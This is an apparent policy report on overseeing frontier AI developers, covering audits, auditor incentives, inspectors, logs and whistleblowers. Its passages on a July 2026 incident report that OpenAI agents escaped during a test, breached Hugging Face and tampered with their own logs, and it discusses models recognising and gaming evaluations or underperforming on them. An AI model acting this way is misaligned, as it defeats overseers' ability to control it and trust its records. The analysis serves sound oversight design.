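A developer can change a model the day after an audit ends. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks, and propose matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily. They would also state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer held. Illinois requires only the annual check, which is reasonable for a company's approval procedures, since they change slowly, but would be too infrequent for the behaviour of its models.

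The most serious objection is that auditors may check documents rather than conduct. In the least demanding review that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm would read material such as published policies and organisation charts. A company could pass it with a well-written framework that its engineers ignored. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about reviews of safety arguments, since documents show how a system is meant to work but not how it performs under stress.

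An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing past decisions at random, following each one through the records, and asking the people involved what happened. Repeating a few of the company's tests also helps, because it can reveal faults that don't show in the paperwork. Illinois requires auditors to describe their methods and the nature of the information they reviewed, so officials who receive the report can look for signs of this work. If the description mentions only policies and organisation charts, officials should give the conclusion little weight.

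## Who should choose, pay and check the auditors?

Even a skilled auditor with full access may have a reason not to report a problem. In most industries, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. An auditor who reports problems may lose the client, while one known for leniency may attract more. Illinois has adopted this arrangement for AI by requiring large frontier developers to hire their own auditors from 2028.

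Close ties to a client can bias even an honest auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Duflo and her co-authors tested whether different incentives could make auditors more truthful.

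### An experiment with polluting factories

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

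Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed 233 under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment:** the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
- **Central payment:** auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
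- **Back-checks:** staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about 10 days after the auditor's visit.
- **Accuracy bonuses:** in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

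Late in the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. These auditors had reported 93% of plants as meeting the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% of plants above it. The table compares the two systems.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
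| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the drop.

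About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

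The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honesty. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated effect on pollution, to 0.11. But Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, including those plants' records of past violations.

Truthful audits also needed a regulator that would act on them. In the year before the study, the Gujarat regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten plants. If a state cannot restrict an AI developer's models, the developer would have less reason to change its behaviour after an audit, even if the auditor is honest.

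The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. There is some evidence that the bonus mattered. When it began, auditors' pollution readings under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group, though the researchers did not randomise the timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another, since an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business without random assignment.

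Gujarat adopted a version of the system statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and according to J-PAL, plants pay a fixed price. 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, adds that academic auditors recheck the work, but it does not list the accuracy bonus among the changes.

### What carries over to AI

The behaviour of the firms that worked under both systems is the result most likely to carry over to AI. It suggests that regulators can get more truthful audits from existing auditors by changing who selects them, how they are paid and whether anyone checks their work. This is encouraging because AI has too few qualified auditors to replace those who are too lenient.

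Back-checks require something that a second team can measure. Parts of an AI audit are easier to back-check than a factory's emissions, which vary from day to day, because the second team can run the same tests on a stored copy of the same model. It can also draw a new sample of internal deployments and look for the approval records. For either check to work, the regulator would have to make the developer preserve the model and the records.

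No instrument measures whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Two competent auditors could honestly disagree about this, or agree because they had learned the same methods and missed the same problems. A bonus for agreeing with the second auditor would then reward conventional opinions. Regulators could avoid this by applying back-checks and bonuses only to factual findings and requiring auditors to state their judgments separately.

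The small number of frontier developers also makes random checks and random assignment less effective. In Gujarat, an auditor who falsified ten readings, each with an independent 20% chance of a back-check, would have had an 89% chance of at least one check (1 − 0.8^10). An AI auditor with one client a year would face only a 20% chance if the regulator rechecked one audit in five. Rechecking a random part of every audit would be better. Random assignment is less effective when there are only three or four possible auditors, because a developer can offer all of them other work.

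### Inspecting the auditors

In the United States, companies still pay their financial auditors, but in 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the audit firms. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, also recommended that companies regularly change auditors, but Congress did not require this.

Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that audit at least 100 public companies. It inspects smaller firms at least every three years, and it must publish a report on each inspection. Its most serious category of finding covers audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The table shows how often inspectors found this at the four largest firms, known as the Big Four. The figures through 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement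 for large audit firms this year*, and the latest come from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

| Inspection year | Big Four audits with such deficiencies |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

These rates do not describe all audits, because inspectors choose most of their cases by risk. A deficiency also does not necessarily mean that a company's accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte. Smaller firms tend to do worse. The rate across all inspected firms was 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB.

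The sharp fall in 2025 could mean that audits improved. EY, whose rate dropped from 28% to 5%, told Ho and Flook that its result came from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient. It puts the probability of such a fall by chance at one in 14,000, and calculates that the existing trend would have led to a rate of 14% or 17%. The SEC had recently cut the PCAOB's budget and staff and replaced all but one of its board members.

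Audit firms see a draft of each report and can ask the board to remove findings. Because this process is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether any firm succeeded, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog calls its own explanation speculative. The 2025 figure looks less strange next to the 2020 rate, which was only 12%. The rate may have risen by 2022 because audits got worse or because inspectors became stricter.

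A deficiency rate depends on the inspectors' standards as well as the quality of the audits. Each year, an AI regulator that published one could have a separate team reinspect some of the previous year's files. If that team found many more problems than the first inspectors had, the regulator would know that its standards had changed.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

METR does not take payment from developers for independent assessments, so its investigation of the July 2026 break-in is a test case for whether refusing a fee is enough to make an investigator independent. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the incident, according to Forlini, and they agreed on terms on July 29. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those terms in detail.

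Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits ending on August 16. They charged no fee but used free credits for OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 at list price. That is within the cost range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit, the least demanding level on their scale.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents and their behaviour, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. The scope also excluded the agents' earlier activity in training and their intrusions into OpenAI's systems after July 13.

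OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general account of the scope and terms. It also commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5%. Those assisting agents made mistakes and sometimes described the attackers' conduct too charitably. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled its investigators.

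The investigators checked whether the transcripts OpenAI supplied were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and 13. This was similar to a back-check, except that OpenAI had supplied both sets of records.

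Critics argued that these terms ruled out independence. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's post of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had broad editorial control and could refuse to invite METR back if it disliked the findings. Another criticised the small team, the narrow scope and the use of a model that had taken part in the attack. A third replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice after their initial access proved insufficient. METR confirms that the later visits followed questions it had raised and gaps it had pointed out in earlier drafts. It also published the limitations that its critics cited.

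A footnote by METR supports part of the criticism. METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with companies and did not want to deter them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

The report is credible as an account of what the agents did during one week. It includes findings that embarrassed OpenAI, such as the agents' tampering with logs, so the company did not use its redaction rights to hide everything damaging. But a regulator cannot judge from it whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its repairs will work. METR refused a fee, which protected it from one kind of pressure, but it still depended on OpenAI for access, data and computing power. OpenAI extended that access twice, though the investigators had no right to demand it.

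METR had asked for much more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes its proposal that companies log incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The investigations would cover the causes of the behaviour in training and whether the company's planned fixes would address them. The table compares the proposal with the access that investigators had at OpenAI.

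| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| See complete transcripts or recreate the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Origins in training out of scope |
| Judge the planned fixes | Out of scope |
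| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

### California's two laws

In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside assessments of AI. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of assessor called an independent verification organisation (IVO). According to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must act on the selection and regulation of IVOs by January 1, 2028. It must also convene working groups on standards and report their findings to the Legislature. Each IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation.

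California's AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises a March version that predates the final amendments. That version banned conflicts of interest and had a state agency handle reports of misconduct. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had also proposed tighter limits on staff moving between auditors and the companies they audit.

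Neither law requires developers to be audited. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments.

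The laws leave open who should pay. McNerney's office says IVOs must be independent of the companies they assess, but the official summary of SB 813 contains no rule on fees or on who picks the assessor. In a voluntary system, the developer will presumably choose the assessor and pay its fees. A general ban on conflicts of interest might not help, because such rules often cover investments and side contracts but allow the audit fee itself.

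Computing costs present the same problem. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, links SB 813 to the $400,000 in credits that METR used. An IVO that takes such credits from a developer it assesses depends on that developer, even if someone else pays the fee. The agency could address both problems in its criteria, for example by requiring IVOs to disclose free credits and all other income from the companies they assess.

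### Four ways to pay for an audit

| Model | Main advantage | Main weakness | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company chooses and pays | Quick to set up; the company can pick a specialist | Rewards leniency | Illinois from 2028 |
| All developers pay into a pool | No developer controls an auditor's fee | Developers may still choose the auditor | The PCAOB's funding |
| The regulator appoints the auditor | A lenient reputation wins no clients | Needs enough qualified auditors and a regulator free of favouritism | Gujarat since 2015 |
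| A public body does the audit | No commercial client | Depends on public budgets, expertise and political support | PCAOB inspections of audit firms |

The first model is weakest when a company has something to hide. The audit matters most then, but the company also has the most to gain from a lenient auditor. Inspections of auditors can limit the damage, as the PCAOB's are meant to do. They would work better if inspectors repeated some of the auditor's tests as well as reading its files.

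A levy can fund an industry's oversight on a large scale. The PCAOB had net operating revenue of $376.1 million in one recent year, and Accounting Today attributes its growth largely to support fees, which public companies and broker-dealers pay. But if each AI developer could still choose its auditor, auditors would compete to please developers even though the money came from a shared pool.

Having the regulator appoint the auditor addresses this directly, and it can work with either a levy or a fixed fee. Suppose six developers each need a $1 million AAL-2 audit, and rechecking a fifth of the work adds a fifth to the cost. The total would be $7.2 million a year, or $1.2 million per developer. A fixed fee would have to be higher for larger companies, or auditors would save money by examining them less thoroughly.

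Public auditors have no commercial client, but public audits have also failed. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because it thought state inspections were not working. Public agencies that audit AI would also have to compete with developers for the few people able to do the work.

The most practical improvement to the state laws now in force or about to take effect would be to let the regulator appoint auditors from a vetted list and set their fees. The law would also have to give those auditors a right of access to the models, records and staff they need. Without it, an appointed auditor would be in much the same position as METR at OpenAI. A separate body should recheck the audits, since a regulator that picked a poor auditor might prefer not to find out. If the legislature received both the auditors' findings and the rechecks, a regulator that had become too lenient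 would find it harder to hide a growing gap between them.

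## What can an oversight body observe for itself?

Auditors see what a developer agrees or is obliged to show them, usually for a limited time. Oversight bodies can also gather evidence themselves, or get it from outsiders with no stake in the developer's reputation. Few of these sources are wholly independent, because the developer still writes its own register entries and provides the model for testing. But officials can compare this evidence with the company's own account.

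| Source | What it reveals | What it misses | Power required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of developers | Which companies the law covers | The models they run | A duty to register |
| Notices of large training runs | That a powerful model is on its way | What the model will be able to do | A duty to notify, and a way to check computing use |
| Government tests | Abilities and safeguards under test conditions | How the company uses the model | The developer's consent or a legal right to the model |
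| Documents and logs | What staff decided and what models did | Anything nobody recorded | A right to demand records and punish false answers |
| Inspectors on site | Daily practice | Whatever a few people lack the time or skill to notice | A right of entry and access to internal systems |
| Cloud providers | How much computing power a customer uses | Its purpose; developers' own data centres | A reporting duty on cloud companies |
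| Customers and victims | Effects outside the company | Causes, and events that stay inside | A place to report, and authority to question developers |

### Notices and the EU AI Office's powers

Officials will learn from New York's register which companies to question, but not what those companies are building. In the EU, according to the European Commission, a developer must notify the Commission once the developer knows that a model it is building will rank among the most advanced. The notice can therefore arrive before training ends, which gives officials time to prepare.

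The United States briefly had a similar rule. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the resulting model weights, and what their safety tests found. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists it as defunct. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold but does not require developers to announce a training run.

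A notice is only a rough guide to danger, since a developer can later make the model much more capable with further training or better tools. Officials need a way to follow it up. Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can request documents from a developer. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model directly, through an ordinary interface or with deeper access that can include source code. It may appoint independent experts to do this, and a European Commission regulation sets out how it selects them. Article 93 then allows it to require changes or have the model restricted,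 withdrawn or recalled. Developers can be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access.

The developers' duties began a year before these powers did. During that year, the Office received information and held technical discussions with developers. Its capacity is uncertain. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

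### The American voluntary framework

The US government mostly tests new models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards institute, has agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

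The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model in development is covered. They may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together.

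As worded, the order covers models based on their hacking ability alone. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking, though CAISI could still test that model. The order also disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without existing statutory authority or a new law.

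The White House has kept the framework secret. In early August officials presented the final version to companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). People familiar with the framework told Axios that it contains no process for publicly reporting incidents and leaves open who in government reviews the models. An earlier report, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), notes that the order classifies the threshold for coverage but not the framework.

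The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to learn what the framework contains, who participates and what legal authority supports it, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government withheld all 30 records it found, despite an agreement. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* dates that agreement to September.

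The government's list of withheld records is itself informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes a seven-page framework dated July 31. It also describes 28 messages, sent to AI companies between June 25 and September 17, that identified partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials had taken the names from confidential customer lists. The arrangement was therefore operating weeks before the framework was finished, and it controlled which customers got early access as well as the models themselves. The list of withheld records does not show what officials tested or found.

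Participation may also be less voluntary than the name suggests. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use until July 1. Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every developer. Forlini (2026) reported that Google also gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model in July.

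This kind of pressure can get officials access to a model, but it does not establish what they may ask for or require them to share what they learn. State regulators may never see the test results, so they cannot base plans on them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If so, the UK AI Security Institute, which discovered one of the year's incidents in its own testing, could lose access to those models.

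### Inspectors who stay

A test before release examines a system once, but the system may run for months. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that intermittent oversight does not give regulators the tools to supervise AI agents or intervene in their actions. Oversight of nuclear power is more continuous. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978, with at least two at each plant.

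The NRC says its resident inspectors spend an ordinary day reading operators' logbooks, watching operators run the plant, observing tests and repairs, and checking that managers have fixed known problems. They sometimes inspect at night or on weekends. Employees can bring safety concerns to them directly. After an accident or fault, the inspectors give the agency its first assessment.

The regulation reproduced by FindLaw requires plants to give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once the inspectors have shown identification and followed security and radiation rules. The plant must also provide them with an office, with 250 square feet as a guide. Its staff may not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to.

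Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, and people who see the same managers every day may start to share their outlook. The NRC therefore limits a posting to seven years, makes inspectors disclose existing relationships with plant staff and discourages them from socialising with employees. Inspectors also inspect other sites to keep their judgment objective. The drawback of rotation is that a new inspector takes time to learn a plant. NRC staff (1997) reported that resident inspectors' average experience had fallen and that departures had risen in each of the previous four years.

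Inspectors can still miss serious problems. The NRC had inspectors stationed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but leaking acid ate a deep cavity into the reactor's steel lid over several years before workers discovered it in 2002. How much inspectors check also depends on the regulator's priorities. Changes approved in March will cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38%, while keeping two resident inspectors at each plant (NRC, 2026). In a September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the agency had properly evaluated the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight.

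An inspector at an AI company would need access to internal systems more than office space. These systems are the nearest equivalent to the control room, and hold the schedule of training runs, the list of models in use, test results, monitoring alerts and security incidents. A regular employee's access would often be too narrow, because AI companies restrict what each team can see. An inspector who could read every team's records at OpenAI might have connected the July outage with the forbidden internet access that one team noticed in May.

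Two people could just as easily have missed the connection among millions of transcripts. They would need software to search the records, preferably not the developer's own model, which METR and Redwood had to rely on at OpenAI.

Placing two inspectors at each of six developers would require only 12 posts, compared with about 150 at the NRC. Those 12 could still be hard to fill, because the developers could offer candidates much higher salaries. A rule against joining a developer soon after inspecting it would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but would also put off some applicants. Moving inspectors between companies is riskier than in nuclear power, because an inspector reassigned from one AI developer to its closest rival would know the first company's valuable trade secrets.

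The arrangement would also need a new legal basis. A nuclear plant needs a licence from the NRC to operate, and the licence holder has to admit inspectors. Developers don't need a licence to train a model, so a legislature would have to create the right of access separately.

### What outsiders notice

Victims can learn of an incident before any official does. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly identified the July intruder as an autonomous AI agent system, and the company told the police. But the company did not know whose system it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

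OpenAI had the records that would have answered this, but it and Hugging Face made the connection almost by chance. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

An agency that received reports from both victims and developers could look for such matches. The victim would need to supply technical details, such as times and network addresses, and the agency would need the authority to ask each developer whether its agents had been active there. On July 16, OpenAI might have answered "no" in good faith, but a specific question would have given it a reason to search its logs.

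Cloud providers can see, for example, a customer's computing use and unusual network traffic. They could help an oversight body confirm a declared training run or discover an undeclared one, but they cannot normally tell what a model is doing. A developer with its own data centres has no outside provider to report on it.

### Models that never leave the company

Most of these sources depend on a planned or actual release. Customers never use an internal model, and the 30 days in the American framework are measured back from a release to trusted partners. The EU's Code of Practice requires a detailed report on a model when the developer places it on the market. Kwon and Casper find that the main document for internal systems is the developer's safety framework, which is much more general.

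California's and New York's laws explicitly cover internal use. Kwon and Casper object that neither law defines key terms such as "extensively" or specifies which changes to a system require a new disclosure between quarterly summaries. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has a larger gap. They find that its enforcement provisions apply only once a developer releases a system externally. Regulators may also be unable to establish that they have authority over an internal model.

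After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for greater visibility into internal deployments and mandatory incident reports, backed by the power to investigate. California's November recommendations would have outsiders test models at every stage from training to deployment. Either proposal would need a trigger other than a model's release. The rules could require a notice when a developer first lets a model above the computing threshold run code, use the internet or direct other agents. The developer would then report again only when it gave the model a new kind of access, not for every small update.

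The trigger would have to cover testing as well as everyday work. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, so a rule limited to "deployment" might not have applied.

### When passing a test proves little

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements they had taken with portable instruments while driving cars on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagen models emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The company blamed technical faults until American regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. In September 2015 it admitted that its software detected laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully switched on the pollution controls only during those tests.

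AI models may also behave differently under test. Developers' recent system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, describe models that show signs of recognising evaluations. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their cars to detect tests, but an AI model can learn what tests look like from its training without anyone intending it. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour, but a good result is harder to interpret.

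Suppose that 10 of every 100 models would behave dangerously in real use. Safe models always pass the test. Dangerous models that recognise they are being tested behave well and also pass. The test catches 90% of the other dangerous models.

| Dangerous models that recognise the test | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
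| None | 1 | 91 | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.5 | 95.5 | 5.8% |
| All | 10 | 100 | 10% |

In the last case officials learn nothing from a passed test, because they already knew that 10% of models were dangerous. A failed test would still be strong evidence of danger in every case, so officials should take bad results seriously even when they can no longer rely on good ones. The same applies to tests of ability, since a model that recognises a test could underperform on it.

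Testers can make evaluations more realistic, but models may also get better at spotting them. The Volkswagen case suggests another check: comparing behaviour in the laboratory with behaviour on the road. For an AI model, this means reading records of its real work and looking for conduct that never appeared in testing. Pre-release tests cannot supply those records, so the testing institute would need access to the developer's logs.

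### Keeping the logs

Logs are useful only if they still exist when someone asks for them. An OpenAI agent first reached the internet on May 26, and OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach 55 days later. If the company had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have lost the evidence of that first escape by then.

The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. These rules would not cover a frontier model that its developer is only testing. Orders to preserve evidence, like the one state attorneys general sent OpenAI, protect only records that still exist when the order arrives.

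The logs also need protection from alteration, including by the models. OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their own actions, so a separate system that agents cannot control should write the log. Software can then compute a short digital fingerprint of each entry combined with the previous entry's fingerprint, so that changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to the regulator each day, officials can detect later tampering by checking whether the log still produces the fingerprints they received. The regulator does not need to keep its own copy of the logs. This method cannot detect an event that the system never recorded or recorded falsely from the start.

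The main objection is privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and work, and a large store of these conversations would attract hackers and police. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as part of a copyright case brought by the New York Times. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy. Its duty to preserve new chats ended that September.

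Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by treating agents' internal activity separately from customers' conversations. A record of an agent's commands during a hacking test usually contains little about private individuals, so a developer could keep it for a year or more. The developer could delete ordinary chats much sooner, unless its monitoring had linked them to a possible incident. Officials could also search the logs on the developer's premises and take only the relevant passages, with names removed.

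These limits would leave some gaps, because a developer might delete the record of a dangerous conversation before recognising the danger. An agent working for a customer handles that customer's private data, so the developer could delete the content and keep only a list of the tools the agent used and the systems it contacted. Investigators could then establish which systems the agent had contacted, though often not why.

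## How can employees report what their company has not?

Logs record what a model did, but not the warnings that staff gave beforehand. According to an October letter from 20 House Democrats, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The lawmakers say the reply was that testing had to be quick to keep the release on schedule (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The lawmakers, who relied on New York Times reporting, complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its August answer to an earlier letter.

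No incident report would have contained those warnings, because nothing had gone wrong yet. METR and Redwood would not have assessed them either, because their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. But the two employees seem to have identified a real weakness. In late October OpenAI said that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the events through them.

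A whistleblower is an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Insiders may know which test a team shortened or whose objection a manager overruled. Visiting testers can also notice problems. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, give examples such as a developer that reports its test results selectively or designs a test that predictably understates a model's abilities.

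### What keeps them quiet

In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a broad confidentiality agreement and losing equity they had already earned. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the agreement would have barred them from ever criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms, but American law still lets companies write contracts like this in most circumstances. A court might refuse to enforce one against a genuine whistleblower, but few employees would want to rely on that.

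Equity deters employees from reporting even without such a contract. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite self-reported data that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. For an engineer with median pay, that is roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year that existing whistleblower laws do not explicitly protect. Foreign employees who lose their jobs may also lose their visas.

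The fear of dismissal is reasonable. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that Koch runs, cites research by Kohn and others on retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. People who had reported internally accounted for more than 90% of the corporate cases. This does not prove that telling a manager is riskier than telling the government, because if nine in ten whistleblowers start by telling their employer, they would make up about 90% of the cases even if both routes were equally risky.

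According to Ganz and Koch, the main deterrent to reporting is the belief that nobody will act. An employee who expects to be ignored has little reason to risk their career. If the lawmakers' account is accurate, the two employees at OpenAI were ignored.

Employees may also have no violation to report. Many whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken a law, and there are still few laws about AI. LawAI imagines a company that releases a model even though tests show that, after a little manipulation, it can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. California's general whistleblower law would not protect an employee who alerted the government unless the release was illegal.

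### One contractor under four laws

Suppose the person who discovers that danger is an independent contractor, hired for three months to test the model. The developer has followed its own safety framework and broken no law. The contractor tells a manager, who goes ahead with the release. The contractor then tells the authorities, and the developer cancels the contract.

The general law in LawAI's example is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which LawAI calls the most important existing protection for staff at frontier companies. It bars employers from retaliating against employees who report a violation of any law or regulation, whether to the government or within the company. It doesn't cover the contractor, who isn't an employee and has no violation to report. A court might decide that the contractor was legally an employee all along, but there would still be no violation to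 report.

SB 53 indirectly extended section 1102.5 by requiring large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks. An employee who reports that a developer has ignored its framework is now reporting a violation of law. This would not help the contractor, whose client followed its framework.

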